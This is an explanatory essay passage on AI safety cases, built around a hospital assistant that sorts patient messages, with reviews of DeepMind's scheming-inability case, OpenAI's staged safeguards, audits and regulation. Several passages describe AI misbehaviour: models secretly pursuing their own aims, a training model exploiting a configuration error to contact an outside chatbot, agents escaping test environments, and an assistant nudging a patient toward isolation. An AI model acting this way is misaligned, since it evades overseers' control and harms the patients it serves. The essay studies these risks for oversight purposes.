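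The hospital's main claim might be that the assistant is safe enough to sort messages, draft replies and make bookings on the public message line until 31 March 2027, or until someone changes the system, whichever comes first. "Safe enough" means within the limits that the hospital's board set beforehand. Four smaller claims support the main one:

| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence | What an outsider needs to check it |
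|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: the assistant misses heart attacks no more often than nurses did, whether or not patients mention pain | The trial used real messages, so the results should hold in similar months | In one month, 18 misses in 6,000 messages, including 12 in the 300 that did not mention pain | The messages without names, the assistant's decisions and the nurses' earlier results |
| Security: nobody using the message line can read another patient's record or alter their booking | The records software refuses requests about anyone but the sender, whatever the model asks for | The access settings, and 5,000 failed attempts by two testers over 40 hours | The settings, the testers' log and permission to attack a copy |
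| Change: the system in use is the one the hospital tested | Nobody can install a new version until staff have repeated the tests | A matching hash of the model's weights and a log of changes | The hash and the log |
| Recovery: staff can take over within ten minutes | Nurses are on duty whenever the assistant is running | A practice takeover that took seven minutes | The right to order another practice without warning |

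Transparency appears in the last column. Without it, an outsider would have to take the argument on trust.

The arguments in a safety case matter too, because they let a reader see what the evidence assumes. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published outline of an AI safety case because it gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the two. In the hospital's case, the argument shows that the trial results apply only to months like those in the trial, so a reader can ask what happens in an epidemic.

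Feakins and colleagues also think that AI developers concentrate too much on the moment of release. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because test aircraft did not crash. The hospital's security claim likewise depends mainly on the design of the records software, which would still refuse a request if an attacker took complete control of the model. The testers' failure adds some support, but would not be enough to establish the claim on its own.

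*Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a paper on AI in healthcare, distinguishes three ways to argue that an AI system will not cause harm: the model is incapable of causing it, outside controls prevent it, or people can trust the model even where it could cause harm. The hospital cannot use the first argument, because any model that can write medical advice can write bad advice. Its security claim relies on the second, outside controls. But suppose an anxious patient writes to the assistant every night, and it gradually encourages her to avoid leaving home. A filter might not flag any single reply. For harm that builds up like this, the hospital would need the third kind of argument, which the paper considers the hardest for the field to make at present.

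### How much confidence an argument deserves

A safety case can look complete and still be wrong. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers look for "defeaters", specific doubts that could overturn part of the argument. The hospital's case has at least two. First, the records software may identify senders by telephone number, which an attacker can fake. Second, the 12 misses in 300 messages match the nurses' rate of 4%, but with so few messages the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

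The hospital can remove the first doubt by sending patients a login code. The second will remain until the hospital has more data. In the meantime, it could send more kinds of message to nurses, or its board could accept the doubt openly and set a date for reviewing it. Either would be better than recording the sub-claim as proved.

Doubts also add up. Suppose the main claim depends on *n* sub-claims, and the doubt about each is *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on up to *dₙ*. The confidence that they are all true is at least

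1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *dₙ*)

If a case depends on four sub-claims and there is a 5% doubt about each, the probability that all four are true is at least 80%. If the doubts are independent, it is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With 20 sub-claims, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, and the figure for independent doubts falls to about 36%. The 5% doubts are opinions rather than measured frequencies, so the results are no more exact than those opinions. The calculation is still a useful warning against trusting a long case because every step seems fairly likely.

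An outside review of a real case found larger problems. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims of its own. In outline, the argument was:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model needs both exceptional skill at acting unnoticed and an understanding of its own situation.
2. Tests show that the model lacks enough of at least one of these.
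3. Therefore the model cannot cause severe harm in this way.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case for about a day a week over three months. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for stating its structure unusually clearly. But they found no definition of "severe harm", no explanation of whether "the model" included its tools and memory, and no date or condition on which the case would expire. Expiry matters because developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that DeepMind argued the model lacks. The reviewers also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model.

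The reviewers challenged the first premise with two accidents that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital example is weaker because its loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which requires a loss of over $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure meets that definition, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. It shows that a single change can pass ordinary checks and still do severe harm, so a model might need less skill at hiding than DeepMind assumed.

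Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that people write to justify a decision they have already made. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their bad effects on how people reason, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case collects evidence about risk from the start of development. They add that the usual reason for adopting safety cases in AI, their success in other industries, is a good one only if AI developers also adopt the methods that made them work. A hospital can guard against paper safety by asking for the case before it signs a contract and by paying someone to look for defeaters.

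### Granting authority in stages

A hospital can deploy an AI system in stages. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes three levels of authority. At the first, the system only monitors and raises alerts. At the second, it makes recommendations, and a person reviews every one. At the third, it may act directly in a few well-defined cases, under continued supervision. The system moves up a level only when evidence from its current level supports the change.

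On this plan, the hospital would start with a trial in which the assistant had no effect on patients, then allow drafts that nurses approve, and finally allow bookings. Bookings need more evidence than drafts because nobody reads them before they take effect. The third level requires "convincing evidence of safe & stable behavior" but gives no numbers, so the hospital would have to set its own. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and similarly suggest that an organisation should match its safeguards to the authority it gives AI, because too few are dangerous and too many waste effort. They present this as a hypothesis that others still need to test.

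OpenAI now applies a staged process to its own models. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training. The company was still writing a framework for this. On 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release.

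EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model and its safeguards must both pass a review before moving to the next stage, and that OpenAI has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow time to meet its safety standards. A review that sometimes delays a product is more credible than one that never does, but it is a safety case only if the company writes out its argument that the system is safe, along with the evidence.

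OpenAI's safeguards differ by stage. During research, the company keeps models off the internet and monitors them because it does not yet rely on their good behaviour. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so the company has to rely more on the model's good behaviour. For public release, OpenAI adds tests by outsiders and investigations of misuse.

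A safety case for the research stage has to show that developers can stop a model quickly as well as detect an escape, as an incident on 20 September illustrates. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model in training exploited a configuration error and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the work did not stop for two and a half hours. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That figure excludes the time people take to decide to give the order.

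### Who should judge

A system's developer has better access than any other judge, including to the weights, the training data and every test result. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. But a developer loses money by delaying a release, and the reviewers of DeepMind's case warn that confirmation bias can weaken arguments that developers write about their own systems. The developer's verdict also cannot cover a hospital's filters, calendar or patients, which the developer has never seen.

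Outside auditors could reduce the conflict of interest. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts verify what leading developers say about safety and security, using information that the public cannot see. They argue that transparency alone is not enough, because some details have to stay confidential and others mean little without expert interpretation. Their four levels of assurance differ in how much an auditor can see:

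| Level | Length of audit | Main access | Expected to be feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through a developer interface, and a few internal documents | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to the models' internals, training records, safety cases and staff | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine anything | Perhaps early 2027 |
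| 4, very high | Continuous | Records that nobody can secretly alter, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for advanced AI in general and that the leading companies soon move to level 2. Audits at these levels can find honest mistakes but are less likely to detect deliberate deception. Their findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, for example if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool. A hospital that receives an audit report should therefore check which version of the system the report covers and what would make it expire.

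Some developers are starting to allow closer inspection. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The arrangement has rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Three of the four organisations employ people who helped write the auditing proposal. This is natural in a small field, but it means many of the people recommending audits work for organisations that could carry them out.

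A certifier would look at results that outsiders can verify. In a proposal published by the Digital Trust Council in July 2026, Papakonstantinou and colleagues call this trustworthy AI and distinguish it from responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes. A developer can follow every recommended step and still produce a bad system. Companies can also abandon good processes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team and Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division. They compare AI to cars, which buyers trust for their performance in tests and on the road as well as for how they are built.

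To judge outcomes, a certifier needs data from the organisations that use a system, such as the hospital's record of which heart patients got an urgent appointment, but it may not need the model's weights. Outcomes exist only after deployment, so the first hospital to use an assistant cannot wait for a certificate based on them. A good record also provides little evidence about rare failures or attacks that nobody has tried yet. To assess these risks, certifiers still need evidence about process and design, as they do for aircraft that have not yet flown a billion hours.

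Unlike a private evaluator, a government examining a model before release can compel the developer to cooperate. It also has a better claim than any company to accept risks on behalf of the public. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. These institutions would need access to the unreleased model, with and without its safeguards, and staff who understand secret information about weapons and cyberattacks. They would mostly assess dangers to the nation, and they could not assess products that other companies later build on the model. Governments can also act after something has gone wrong. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its AI agents escaped from test environments, and is asking a court to order safeguards.

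If the assistant counts as a medical device, a health regulator could examine it in nearly the same form as the hospital uses it. Otherwise only the hospital can judge the whole system, because nobody else has all of the filters, the calendar, the patients' messages and the admission records. The hospital cannot see how the publisher trained the model, so it needs the publisher's safety case and, ideally, an auditor's report. Before the trial begins, the hospital's board should set limits on residual risk, with advice from nurses and patients, and publish those limits. The patients should include people who have had heart attacks without chest pain, since they bear most of the remaining risk.
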